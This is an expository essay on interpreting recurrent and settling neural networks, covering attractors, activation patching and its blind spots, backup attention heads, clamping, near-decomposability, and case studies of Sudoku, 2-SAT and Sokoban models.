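The path series describes small changes around one fixed point. If a network has several attractors, a larger patch can move the state into another basin, and the final effect then changes abruptly from none to a different answer. When the one-variable solver has settled at 1, patching its state to 0.1 has no lasting effect, but patching it to −0.1 sends it to −1, the other solution of the Sudoku grid. The seven-unit network has a similar threshold between three and four flipped units.

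A unit can therefore be important and appear to do nothing. This happens even with a single attractor. If we set unit 2 of the two-unit network to zero once and then release it, it climbs back to 4.74, although most of unit 1's value comes from unit 2. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (Steele, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing in a model of tumour growth. A treatment that shrinks the tumour once only delays its growth, and the tumour regrows along its old curve to the same final size. The measured effect depends on when we measure it, and standard causal graphs don't show whether it will last. Steele and colleagues distinguish such changes of state from changes to the dynamics, such as a lower growth rate, and an ordinary activation patch is of the first kind.

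Language models can undo patches too. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro-2.6B, which applies the same 48 layers four times. When they replaced an intermediate concept during the second loop, the answer changed to match in 21% of trials. In the failed trials, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 among possible tokens by the end of the second loop, then fell to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place. Wang and Reid conclude that the later loops derive the answer again from the context, which could happen without an attractor.

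False positives are just as serious. If a network always settles on one of the two solutions to the four-clue Sudoku grid, patching any of the twelve open cells would change the whole grid, because each open cell determines all the others. Each would look equally decisive, even for cells outside its row, column and box, so the patching results wouldn't show which rules connect which cells.

Trained puzzle solvers have such boundaries. For one puzzle that the HRM solved only after a long delay, Ren and Liu started the hidden state at many points around a correct attractor and a wrong one. States nearer the correct attractor reached the solution in one or two updates, while those nearer the wrong one got stuck there for many updates or permanently. A clear boundary separated the two regions. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) finds similar basins in a related model on several kinds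 of puzzle, and uses random noise at each step to push the state out of wrong attractors. If noise can change the answer, a changed answer after a patch is weak evidence that the patch's content mattered. Researchers should at least compare the patch's effect with that of a random patch of the same size.

Treating the whole loop as a single node and studying only what goes in and comes out can sometimes avoid these problems. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (2026) explains that replacing a loop with a map from its inputs to its settled outputs is legitimate when its equilibrium equations have a unique solution. With two attractors, the same input can lead to two outputs, so the map must also take the starting state into account.

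### Causes that patching misses

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that patching can miss causes even in networks without loops. Patching uses a counterfactual definition of cause, in which A causes B if B would not have happened without A. If two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have broken it, then by this definition neither rock caused it to break. Likewise, two neurons may each be enough to push a third close to its maximum, so removing either one changes almost nothing.

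In a variant called preemption, one cause acts while another stands in reserve. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures this in a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model has to supply "Mary", and three attention heads write that name to the output. Removing all three lowers the score gap between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

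Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown two causes acting at once in this fully redundant way in large language models. Effects in those models usually add up, so each cause makes a measurable difference. I expect the problem to be worse in constraint networks. In a finished 4×4 Sudoku grid, the other three digits in a cell's row are enough to determine its digit, and so are the other three in its column or its box. A unit that receives all three influences at full strength could lose any two of them and keep its value.

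He also argues that causal dependence need not carry over from one link to the next. A boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder doesn't save the hiker's life. It affects the hiker's survival both by creating the danger and by prompting the ducking, and these effects cancel out. Feedback often produces such cancellations. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021) analyses systems in which a variable returns exactly to its old value after a lasting disturbance. For example, opening a window in a room with an ideal thermostat doesn't change the final temperature, although the heating works harder.

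If B depends on A and C depends on B, then C also depends on A, provided that B lies on every path from A to C and A can set B to any value. Mueller thinks that single neurons, heads or features will rarely meet these conditions. The entire residual stream at one layer and the entire state of a settling network between two updates are both bottlenecks, but neither is easy to interpret.

Mueller therefore recommends reading each edge of a circuit as a claim about only the two nodes it connects, and keeping nodes that matter locally even if they barely affect the output. In a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model, one key feature had no incoming edges. When Mueller used that feature as the target instead of the output, he found a chain of features leading to it, from particular numbers to lists of numbers to increasing sequences. This method works well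 in a network with layers, but in a loop it recovers the individual connections without showing what they do together.

### Patching several parts, clamping and resettling

The obvious remedy for redundancy is to intervene on several parts at once, but the number of combinations grows too fast to try them all. Twelve units have 4,095 non-empty subsets, and 64 units have about 10¹⁹. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining two tests that require less computation. Noising puts activations from a corrupted run into a normal one, and finds all the inputs to a component that needs every one of them (an AND gate). Denoising puts normal activations into a corrupted run, and finds all the inputs to a component that needs only one (an OR gate).

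But many settling networks contain units that follow a majority. Suppose a unit has five inputs of equal weight. Corrupting one input still leaves a majority of four to one, so noising doesn't change the unit's output. Restoring one input in a corrupted run leaves a majority of four to one for the corrupted value, so denoising doesn't change the output either. Both tests would miss all five inputs if we changed them one at a time.

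Gong and colleagues look for backups by removing a known set of components S first. They then score every other component u by

(effect of removing u when S is gone) − (effect of removing u when S is present)

This ranking identified the eight backup heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that left the model intact scored 0.665. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, with similar damage to the model, the score fell to about 0.40. So the method depends on removing the right set first, and a network in which every unit supports every other may not have such a set.

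Wider interventions at one place can also reveal effects that narrow ones miss. When Wang and Reid removed one concept's direction from Ouro's second loop, all 42 correct answers stayed correct. When they removed the ten directions that best reconstructed each state, only 6 stayed correct. Removing ten random token directions left 87–97% of answers intact across the models they tested, so the damage was not just a result of removing more directions.

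Another repair is to keep the patch in place so that the network can't undo it. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) defines such a clamp as replacing a variable's equilibrium equation with a constant and leaving all the other equations unchanged. In Ouro, clamping the new concept through all three remaining loops raised the success rate from 21% to 38%. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) uses sustained interventions to explain how a recurrent network switches between two regions of its state space. Suppressing a group of "kick" neurons stopped the switching and was consistent with a return to a single fixed point, while suppressing control neurons left the switching intact. This is a good use of clamping because the hypothesis was about the dynamics and the controls were specific.

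A clamp changes the network it is meant to explain, however, and can even stop it from settling. Take three units with

z₁ = 1 + 1.2z₂ − z₃, z₂ = z₁, z₃ = z₁

The loop through unit 2 amplifies unit 1's activity and the loop through unit 3 restrains it, so the network settles at 1.25. If we clamp unit 3 at zero, only the amplifying loop remains and unit 1 grows without limit. *backShift* (2015) warns that an intervention can cause this by blocking every loop except one. For a linear network to still settle under such interventions, its spectral radius must be below 1, and so must the size of the product of the influences around each loop.

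The remaining option is to patch the state once, let the network settle again, and compare where it ends up. Because the network runs normally after the patch, this measures the patch's total effect on the final answer. If there is only one attractor, the network always returns to it, and every unit gets a score of zero. If there are several, a researcher can increase the patch until the answer changes, which measures the distance in that direction to the boundary between the attractors' basins. But this doesn't explain why the boundary is there, and the distance may change during a run. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that the causal contributions of the HRM's two internal states varied with the task it was trained on and the stage of inference.

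The direction of the patch also matters. Ren and Liu report that pushing the HRM's state in an arbitrary direction usually destroys its coherence, so the network may end up in a state it would never reach by itself. Copying a state from another run is safer, but copying only some of the units may still create a mixed state that no run produces.

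## Can settling be unrolled into an ordinary circuit?

A researcher can draw any finite run of a settling network as a graph without loops. The graph contains one copy of every unit for each step, and each arrow goes from a unit at one step to a unit it influences at the next. Unit A at step 3 depends on unit B at step 2, which depends on unit A at step 1, so the loop between A and B becomes a chain. Engineers routinely train recurrent networks in this unrolled form. Since every run on a real computer ends, a loop-free circuit always exists, which is a strong objection to the idea that circuit analysis can't handle settling.

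Unrolling also stops the path series from diverging. No path can have more steps than the run, so for a linear network the sum is finite and gives the exact final state.

The objection is correct, but every program that halts has a loop-free graph of this kind, including programs that nobody understands. The graph is a complete record of a run, which isn't enough to explain it. An unrolled graph becomes an explanation only if a researcher can prune it until it is much shorter than the run, and if the pruned version also covers other runs.

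### Length and generality

Updating every unit of the 4×4 Sudoku network once adds 64 nodes and 640 edges to the unrolled graph. Twenty rounds of updates would therefore give 12,800 edges, and the graph would cover only one puzzle and one starting state. But all the weights follow from the single "exactly one" rule. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made the general point in 1962 that the shortest description of a process is often the law that produces each state from the one before. For the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, that law is "add 2".

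In the seven-unit Hopfield network, an unrolled graph describes only one sequence of corrections. The network can correct up to three flipped units in any order, so there are 260 possible sequences, each with its own graph. The rule that every unit moves towards the value the majority supports covers all 260.

Sometimes the pruned graph is short and general. For example, a recurrent network might solve the five-clue grid by filling in one forced cell per step. After pruning, its unrolled graph would be an ordered list of eliminations, which is an ordinary circuit. Work on a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban also shows that recurrence doesn't rule out a circuit. An ordinary transformer has no loops but could still settle, with each successive layer carrying out one round.

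Both sides can therefore agree that the graph exists but disagree about its value. Wimsatt, in *Complexity and Organization*, quotes Simon's remark that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist". A reductionist explains a whole through its parts, while a holist thinks that some wholes need explanations of their own. Wimsatt observes that philosophers and scientists can accept the remark and draw quite different lessons from it.

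### When does it make sense to give each part a job?

Simon also described systems that people can understand part by part, which he called nearly decomposable. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose the two cubicles in one room are at 30° and 20°, and the two in the next room are at 20° and 10°. Every hour, each cubicle's temperature moves 40% of the way towards its neighbour's and 1% of the way towards that of the matching cubicle in the other room. After three hours, the cubicles within each room differ by less than 0.1°, but the room averages still differ by 9.4°. The averages take about ten days to come within 0.1° of each other.

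In the short run, each part behaves almost independently. In the long run, the parts affect one another only through aggregates such as a room's average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough. A network meets the equivalent condition if we can sort its units into groups so that the large entries of the Jacobian lie within groups and only small ones connect different groups. Even if there is feedback inside the groups, a researcher can treat the settled groups as the nodes of an ordinary circuit, provided each group settles quickly and passes on a summary.

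The 4×4 Sudoku network doesn't meet this condition under any obvious grouping. If we group the units by cell, 7 of each unit's 10 connections lead outside its group. Grouping by box leaves 4 outside, and grouping by digit leaves 3. The connections between groups are not especially weak in any of these cases.

Simon expected most complex systems in nature to be nearly decomposable, because evolution can build them from stable subassemblies without starting over after every failure. This argument gives little reason to expect the same of trained networks, since training usually adjusts all the weights together and doesn't need any part to work alone. Simon also warned that complex systems without this structure might largely escape our understanding.

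The philosophers of science William Bechtel and Robert Richardson later distinguished component systems from integrated ones. In a component system, the organisation matters, but each part's own makeup determines what it does, so researchers can study the parts in isolation and then put them back together. Assigning a function to a particular part, called localisation, is a sound strategy for such systems. In an integrated system, feedback and mutual correction help determine what each part does. Removing a part then shows how the rest behaves without it, which may reveal little about the part's normal job. The psychologist Richard Gregory gave the example of a radio that hums when someone removes a resistor, which does not mean that the resistor's job is to suppress hum.

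Researchers often can't tell at first which kind of system they are studying. In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel describes how they commonly start with a model in which signals run straight through, then discover feedback and end up with a model of an integrated system. So it is reasonable to try decomposition first, as long as they watch for signs that it is failing.

Some philosophers think decomposition often fails. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both localisation and decomposition. Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, replies that such arguments refute only "atomism", the extreme view that each part has a function we can specify with little reference to the rest of the system. Burnston instead allows a part's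 function to change with context. Decomposition then requires only that we can specify what each part does in a given context, and that different parts change their functions in different ways.

One of Burnston's examples is MT, a region of the visual cortex that neuroscientists long described as a motion area. About 94% of its cells also respond to depth, so that description is incomplete. But MT represents depth whether an object is moving or still, so the depth function holds across a range of contexts and supports predictions. A good account distinguishes changes in context that alter a part's function from those that don't.

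This defence of decomposition is convincing when there are few contexts. In the room network, for example, the role of "window" in an office depends on whether "drapes" is on, which is still easy to state. But if a unit's role changed with every pattern of activity in 63 other units, the list of contexts would be as long as the unrolled graphs it was meant to replace.

*Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, makes a related defence. It argues that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to look for in these pathways. A neural network could likewise fail Simon's test of near-decomposability and still have parts worth studying separately.

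### Are large networks too complex for circuits?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the holist case about AI itself. They argue that modern networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts joined by weak nonlinear connections, and that scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule.

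They also argue that a frontier model's behaviour probably can't be compressed into an explanation a person could hold in mind. The model's weights can fill terabytes, while such an explanation might take less than a kilobyte. If an explanation that short captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a far simpler model. Compressing the explanation also discards rare cases that follow no simple rule, and the risks often arise in those cases.

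Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite DeepMind researchers who spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Models often keep much of their overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which Hendrycks and Hiscott take as evidence that organisation matters more than individual components. They recommend starting with high-level patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can identify and then strengthen or suppress.

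The compression argument is strong against a short account of everything a language model does, but weaker against an account of one behaviour. Sudoku did allow the simplification that was supposed to be unlikely. Hoover and colleagues solved every test puzzle with an energy that had a single penalty for equal digits, a short rule that still produced long runs. The evidence from removing layers is also ambiguous, because backup components like those in GPT-2 small could also keep the behaviour intact, and these components can have quite specific functions.

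In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts disputes the broader claim that faithful explanations must become useless as systems become more complex. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists keep studying systems with none of these advantages. In *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, Gao defends full reverse engineering, citing progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. He also argues that mechanistic understanding helps most when behaviour alone can't separate competing hypotheses. This applies to settling, since two networks can give the same answers by different means.

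Potts is right that access makes a difference. A neuroscientist can't return a brain to an earlier state and change one cell, but a researcher can do the equivalent with an artificial network thousands of times. This lets researchers test whether a compact circuit exists, though it doesn't guarantee that one does.

### Five tests

| Test | Result that favours a circuit | Result that favours settling |
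|---|---|---|
| Add paths to the explanation, shortest first | A few paths recover most of the answer, and the same ones work on other inputs | Each path adds a little, or the total swings back and forth |
| Change the starting state | The answer is right only from the usual start | Many starts lead to a few stable answers |
| Disturb the state once | The error lasts until the output | The error shrinks over several steps |
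| Reorder the updates | The computation breaks | The network still reaches a stable answer |
| Track one quantity computed from the whole state | Nothing falls throughout on new runs | An energy chosen beforehand always falls, and its low points predict where runs stop |

For the first test, a researcher plots the share of the behaviour that the k shortest paths recover as k grows. In the network of two mutually supporting units, that share is 1 − w²ᵏ, so at w = 0.9 the ten shortest paths recover only 88% of unit 1's value. A slow rise doesn't prove settling, because the answer may instead depend on a long chain of eliminations. In that case the short paths may recover nothing, even though one long path accounts for all of the behaviour, so the researcher should also rank the paths by contribution.

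The measure of recovery matters as much as the curve. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate among interpretability researchers from the time of GPT-4, discusses a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying. One account recovered 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific one recovered 30–40%. One side wanted explanations of whole models to recover about 99%, because GPT-2 small already gets most of the way to GPT-4 on this kind of score, so an explanation with a lower score could leave out everything that makes the larger model capable. The other side thought 99% was unrealistic, partly because replacing a component can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the explanation. If simple elimination fills most of the cells in a Sudoku, an explanation could likewise score well while missing how the network fills the rest. It would be better to score only the cells that elimination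 can't fill.

A network that settles and has only one attractor gives the same answer from every starting state, but so does an ordinary circuit that overwrites its state with the input at the first step. Comparing the intermediate states helps to tell the two apart, because settling brings different starting states together gradually. If a settling network has several attractors, its answer should depend on the starting state.

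Disturbing a computation partway through can help show whether it is settling. Suppose we estimate the square root of 2 by repeatedly averaging the current estimate x with 2/x. If we change the estimate to 3, the next values are 1.83, 1.46 and 1.415, so the error soon disappears. If we instead add 3 to a running total halfway through a sum, the final total is wrong by 3. But recovery can have other causes, since a language model may derive its answer again from the prompt, or a backup component may take over. A more precise test of settling is to measure how fast a small error shrinks near an attractor and compare that with the rate predicted from the Jacobian.

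Reordering can give misleading results in both directions. Updating units together instead of one at a time can stop a Hopfield network from settling. Even with one-at-a-time updates, two units joined by a weight of 1 and started at (+1, −1) end at (−1, −1) if the first unit updates first and at (+1, +1) if the second does. The test should therefore be whether the network reaches a stable answer, even if that answer changes with the order. Some steps in an ordinary circuit can also be reordered, because they don't depend on each other. For example, a solver working on the five-clue grid can begin with either the 4 in the top right cell or the 3 at the start of the second row.

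After seeing a run, a researcher can easily find some quantity that falls throughout it. For example, the number of steps remaining falls at every step of any run that ends, but calculating it requires running the network. A useful energy must be calculable from the network's current state alone, and it must also fall on runs that weren't used to choose it. Failing to find one doesn't rule out settling, because some networks settle without a known energy.

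A program that solves Sudoku by elimination shows why a researcher needs several tests. It reaches the same result in any order, and the number of digits still possible falls at every step, so by the last two tests it looks like settling. But each deletion has a specific reason that a circuit could show. The program also never undoes a step, so it keeps a wrong digit if we enter one, which again suggests a circuit. However, a settling network can also keep a wrong digit if the change pushes it into another basin, so the researcher has to try disturbances of several sizes.

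## Which constraint-solving networks have been explained by circuits?

Researchers have explained large parts of three networks trained on problems with many interacting constraints. One solves Sudoku, one decides whether a logical formula has a solution, and one plays Sokoban. The first two are ordinary transformers. The Sokoban network is the most surprising of the three because it is recurrent and keeps revising its plan.

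### A transformer that writes out its Sudoku solutions

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an 8-layer transformer on traces, or step-by-step records, of a conventional program solving Sudoku puzzles. The program first fills every naked single, a cell with only one possible digit left. If there are none, it looks for a hidden single, a digit with only one possible place left in some row, column or box. If there are none of those either, it picks one of the cells with the fewest possible digits, writes a marker that opens a branch, and guesses. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the program writes a second marker and tries another digit. The transformer learned to produce such traces given only the clues, and it solved 97.5% of 150,000 test grids.

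Earlier work had suggested that transformers trained this way keep track of which digits are possible in each cell. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) prompted a similar model with the position of an empty cell. If their solver still allowed three digits there, for example, they compared those with the model's three highest-scoring digits. On puzzles that the model solved, the average overlap was 93% with 35 cells filled and 99% with 75 filled. But they read the model's digits from its output scores, so the result didn't show how the network computed them.

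Kniazev and Fijalkow looked inside, at the residual stream just after the last clue. They trained three families of linear probes:

- 81 probes, one per cell, predicted which digit the cell contains. Their accuracy never rose above about 80%.
- 729 probes predicted whether a given digit is still possible in a given cell. They were perfect in layers 4 to 6.
- 243 probes predicted whether a given digit is already present in a given row, column or box (27 units times 9 digits). They were perfect from the middle layers onwards.

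The 729 "possible here" directions are built from the 243 "absent from this unit" directions. A digit is possible in an empty cell exactly when it is absent from the cell's row, column and box, so a network could make each "possible here" direction by adding the three matching "absent from this unit" directions. If the 243 directions were all perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between the "possible here" directions for two cells would be 1/3 when the cells share one unit, 2/3 when they share two, and zero when they share none. At layer 6, the measured averages were about 0.33, 0.65 and −0.02. The network therefore represents the board mainly in terms of rows, columns and boxes. By contrast, earlier researchers had found one feature per square in a transformer trained on the board game Othello.

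To test whether the model uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards where it was about to place a digit d in some cell. They then edited the activation x so that d appeared to be present already in that cell's row, column and box:

x′ = x + Σ (w·y − w·x) w

Here y is the activation one placement later, when d is on the board, and the sum runs over the three unit-length probe directions w. The patch changed the model's top prediction in about 99% of cases. At layer 4, the score of the original placement fell by 25 logits on average, from about 17. The new top prediction was still a legal move on the original board about three quarters of the time, so the patch had not simply broken the model.

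The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the patch changed at least 95% of top predictions at every layer, including early layers where the stable representation had not yet formed. The size of the drop is more informative, since it was 9 to 15 logits in the first three layers tested and 19 to 25 in later layers.

Attention heads in the middle layers appear to write at least some of this information into the residual stream. Many of them read mainly from one box or from a band of three neighbouring boxes. One head that reads from three columns lowers a digit's score throughout any of those columns that already contains it, and raises the score in columns that don't. When the researchers replaced the outputs of three such heads with their averages, the logits of illegal placements rose by 0.9 to 1.7 in each head's own region and fell slightly in a comparable region. These effects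 are much smaller than the patch's effect, probably in part because several heads can cover the same region.

The final layer then determines which cell to fill. Its MLP contains 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell has exactly one possible digit, and together they cover all 81 cells. An active neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by almost the same amount. This works because the earlier layers have already ranked the correct digit first within its cell in 98.8% of cases.

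The top right cell of the five-clue 4×4 grid shows how these parts work together. In a smaller version of this circuit, heads that read the top row would suppress 1 and 2 in that cell, and heads that read the last column would suppress 3. That would leave 4 with the highest score in the cell. The cell's own neuron would then raise all the scores in that cell, putting it ahead of the other cells.

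Kniazev and Fijalkow confirmed the neurons' role on 1,000 boards with two naked singles. When they removed the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill, the probability of that placement fell by 0.59. The other naked single's score rose slightly, so the damage was specific to one cell.

The paper overstates its result by calling it an end-to-end account of how the model solves the puzzle. The analysis covers naked singles, and even there it doesn't fully explain how the heads select where to look. It doesn't cover hidden singles, the choice of a guess, or the decision to abandon a branch. It also doesn't explain how the model disregards placements from a failed branch, which remain in its context.

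*Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025) reports that seven standard human strategies solve only 1.9 million of the 3 million puzzles in the dataset that Kniazev and Fijalkow used. Naked and hidden singles are two of those seven, so more than a third of the puzzles must require a guess. A model that solves 97.5% of such grids must handle most of the puzzles that require a guess well, by means that nobody has yet described.

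### Satisfiability by brute force

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that takes a logical formula and outputs, in a single pass, whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies it. The formulas are 2-SAT problems, which are lists of clauses that each require at least one of two conditions to hold. The clause "a or b", for example, rules out making both variables false. Together, "a or b", "not a or b" and "a or not b" can be satisfied only by making both true. Adding "not a or not b" rules that out too, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

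The formulas had ten clauses and at most five variables, so each had no more than 32 possible assignments. The network had two layers and answered 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

The first layer parses the formula. At the second condition in each clause, it attends mainly to the clause's two conditions, so the activation at that position represents the whole clause. The second layer collects the clauses from these ten positions and evaluates them. Of the 512 neurons in its MLP, only 34 noticeably affect the answer, all pushing it towards "satisfiable". Each responds to formulas that certain assignments satisfy. Strong activity in any one of them produces the answer "satisfiable", so the output stage works like a logical OR.

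The network therefore checks the possible assignments in parallel. This would quickly become impractical with more variables, since 20 variables have over a million assignments. Efficient algorithms for 2-SAT exist, but the network does not need one with only five variables.

This summary simplifies how individual neurons behave. Many respond to several assignments, and sometimes a satisfying assignment lowers a neuron's activity. Palumbo and colleagues therefore compared two explanations. In the simpler one, a neuron becomes active if any assignment in a certain set satisfies the formula. The more complex one uses a decision tree for each neuron, which can also capture cases where a satisfying assignment lowers activity.

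To test explanations like these, they divide the network and the explanation into matching stages. One function, α, decodes the network's activations into symbols such as clauses, and another, γ, turns symbols back into activations. A valid explanation must then satisfy four axioms:

- **Prefix equivalence:** running the explanation from the input up to some stage gives the same symbols as decoding the network's activations at that stage.
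- **Component equivalence:** a single stage of the explanation, given the network's own decoded input to that stage, produces the right symbols.
- **Prefix replaceability:** replacing all the network's stages up to some point with the explanation leaves the final answer unchanged.
- **Component replaceability:** replacing just one stage leaves the final answer unchanged.

Each axiom allows failures on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Component equivalence, for example, requires

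P[ αᵢ(tᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(tᵢ₋₁)) ] ≥ 1 − ε

where tᵢ stands for the network's activations after stage i and hᵢ is the explanation's version of that stage. The table gives the component results, as upper bounds on the error rate with 95% confidence.

| Stage | Wrong internal state | Changed answer after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Evaluating, simple explanation | 30.9% | 0.3% |
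| Evaluating, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Combining with OR | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The two middle rows show why checking only the final answer isn't enough. The simple explanation predicts the answer better than the decision trees, but it is wrong about the neurons much more often. The output stage needs only one active neuron, so mistakes about the others often don't change the answer. The 18.2% overstates how often individual neurons are wrong, because one wrong neuron among the 34 counts as a failure for the whole formula. If the errors were independent, each neuron would be wrong only about 0.6% of the time.

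The first row has the opposite problem. The researchers decoded every clause in the test set correctly, yet replacing the real activations with standard ones for each clause changed up to 4.2% of answers. The real activations must carry something extra that later stages use. For the evaluating stage, the researchers had to set their predicted neuron activity well above the decoding threshold when they put it back into the network. Otherwise, the replacement changed about 13% of answers for the simple explanation and 25% for the decision trees.

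This is strong evidence for the parse-then-check account and weaker evidence for any exact description of the neurons. The prefix axioms are especially useful for longer computations, where small errors at each stage can grow into a large one.

### A Sokoban player that revises its plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers that it applies three times before each move, and it carries its internal state over to the next move. It was trained with rewards for solving levels and was never shown a plan.

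Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) showed in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that the network forms a plan. A linear probe could predict the direction in which boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead, with over 90% accuracy. The plan became longer and more accurate as the network ran. When the researchers gave the network six extra thinking steps, by repeatedly showing it the opening position without carrying out its moves, its success rate rose by 4.7%. The benefit was greater on levels with longer solutions and shrank slightly beyond 16 extra steps.

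The network also creates extra planning time for itself. It often walks in a circle before making a push that it can't undo, and its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later explained how the plan works. The network's internal state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the level. In 20 of them, a high value on a square means that a box there will later be pushed in a particular direction, such as right. Another 10 do the same for the player's movements, and 29 combine several directions. A person can read the plan from these 59 "path channels" without training a probe.

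Erasing what the path channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41%. Editing the box channels made the network take a different action chosen by the researchers in 86% of trials.

The network builds paths with small grids of weights, called kernels, that it applies in the same way at every square. If R(s) is the "push right" value at square s, part of its next value has the form

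a R(s − 1) + b R(s + 1)

with a and b both positive. The first term extends a path forwards from a box, and the second extends it backwards from a target. Suppose that a target lies three squares to the right of a box. The network first activates "push right" at both ends of the route, and one application of the kernels fills the gap between them. Other, weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channels to another's, which lets a path turn a corner.

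The network backtracks by using the same kernels to carry negative values from walls back along the path. In one level, the path from the target ran into a wall, and the negative value spread back to the last junction, weakening that route until the network switched to an alternative. When the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network kept the route and planned a path through the wall. Across 512 levels, this kind of intervention prevented the network from pruning the blocked route in 85% of cases for channels that represent distant moves, but in only 49% for those that represent imminent moves, where other mechanisms also suppress activity.

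If two routes are equally good, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square. A small initial advantage grows until only one direction is left. This resembles the "exactly one" rule in a hand-designed Hopfield network, except that here training produced the negative weights. Removing the kernels between two competing directions left both routes active.

The network behaves like a settling system in other ways too. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues forced it to follow a worse plan, and it usually returned to a better one once they stopped. The board is always part of the input, though, so the network may simply have computed the plan again. The later study shows that the starting state affects which route the network chooses. It normally chooses short routes, but only because they connect first. When the researchers partly filled in two routes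 so that each was two squares from completion, it chose the 13-step route over the 7-step one.

Even its failures on large levels seem to come from weak feedback. The network was trained on 10×10 grids, and on much larger ones its paths fade after 10 to 15 squares. If each application of a kernel passed on 0.8 of the activity, only 4% would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the factor to 0.96 and leave 54%, while multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 1.12, so the activity would grow at every step. The real network is nonlinear and these factors are only an illustration, but Taufeeque and colleagues saw both effects. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 let the network solve one type of maze at sizes up to 25×25 instead of 15×15. Multiplying them by 1.4 left it stuck in a loop on a 40×40 level, with chaotic activity elsewhere on the board.

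The researchers found similar path channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. But they couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. They also can't explain why small, seemingly irrelevant changes to an obstacle can change the plan. In the earlier study, they looked for an explicit estimate of how good each plan was and didn't find one. They now think the path channels partly serve this purpose, since the network chooses the plan with stronger activity.

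### Why did these analyses succeed?

The most obvious explanation for the Sudoku model is that it writes its work down. Both its guesses and its decisions to abandon them become part of the text, so each forward pass only has to produce the next entry, and the search is spread across many passes.

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, prove that such a division of labour is possible. They construct a 7-layer transformer that can decide whether any 3-SAT formula, which has three conditions per clause, can be satisfied, up to a chosen number of variables and clauses. A single pass compares all the clauses with the current partial assignment and makes any deduction that follows. The transformer writes out its guesses and reversals as text, so harder formulas need more text but not more layers. With p variables, the text may need as many as p × 2ᵖ⁺¹ tokens,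 but most of the formulas they tried needed no more than 8p × 2^(0.08p). For 20 variables, these limits are about 42 million and 485 tokens.

A construction doesn't show what trained models do, but Shah and colleagues provide a fairly direct test. They trained the same 8-layer architecture on the same kind of puzzle while changing only the order in which it filled the cells:

- In a fixed order, from top left to bottom right, it solved 7.2% of puzzles.
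- In a random order, it solved about 1%.
- In the order that a solver had used, with easier cells first, it solved 87.2%.

In the fixed order, the next digit often depends on long chains of reasoning about cells that are still empty, while the solver's order usually allows a much shorter route. When the third model also received the solver's choice of which cell to fill next, it got 99.0% of cells right. So most of its mistakes without that information came from choosing the wrong cell. In Kniazev and Fijalkow's model, the 91 neurons in the last layer select the cell.

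These results also complicate the explanation, because Shah and colleagues' traces contained no guesses or backtracking. A good order can therefore help a great deal even when the text doesn't record a search. The traces also left out some deductions. Five of their solver's seven strategies only eliminate possibilities, and the model had to work out the effects of these eliminations, which the traces omitted, so a single pass can involve more than one simple step.

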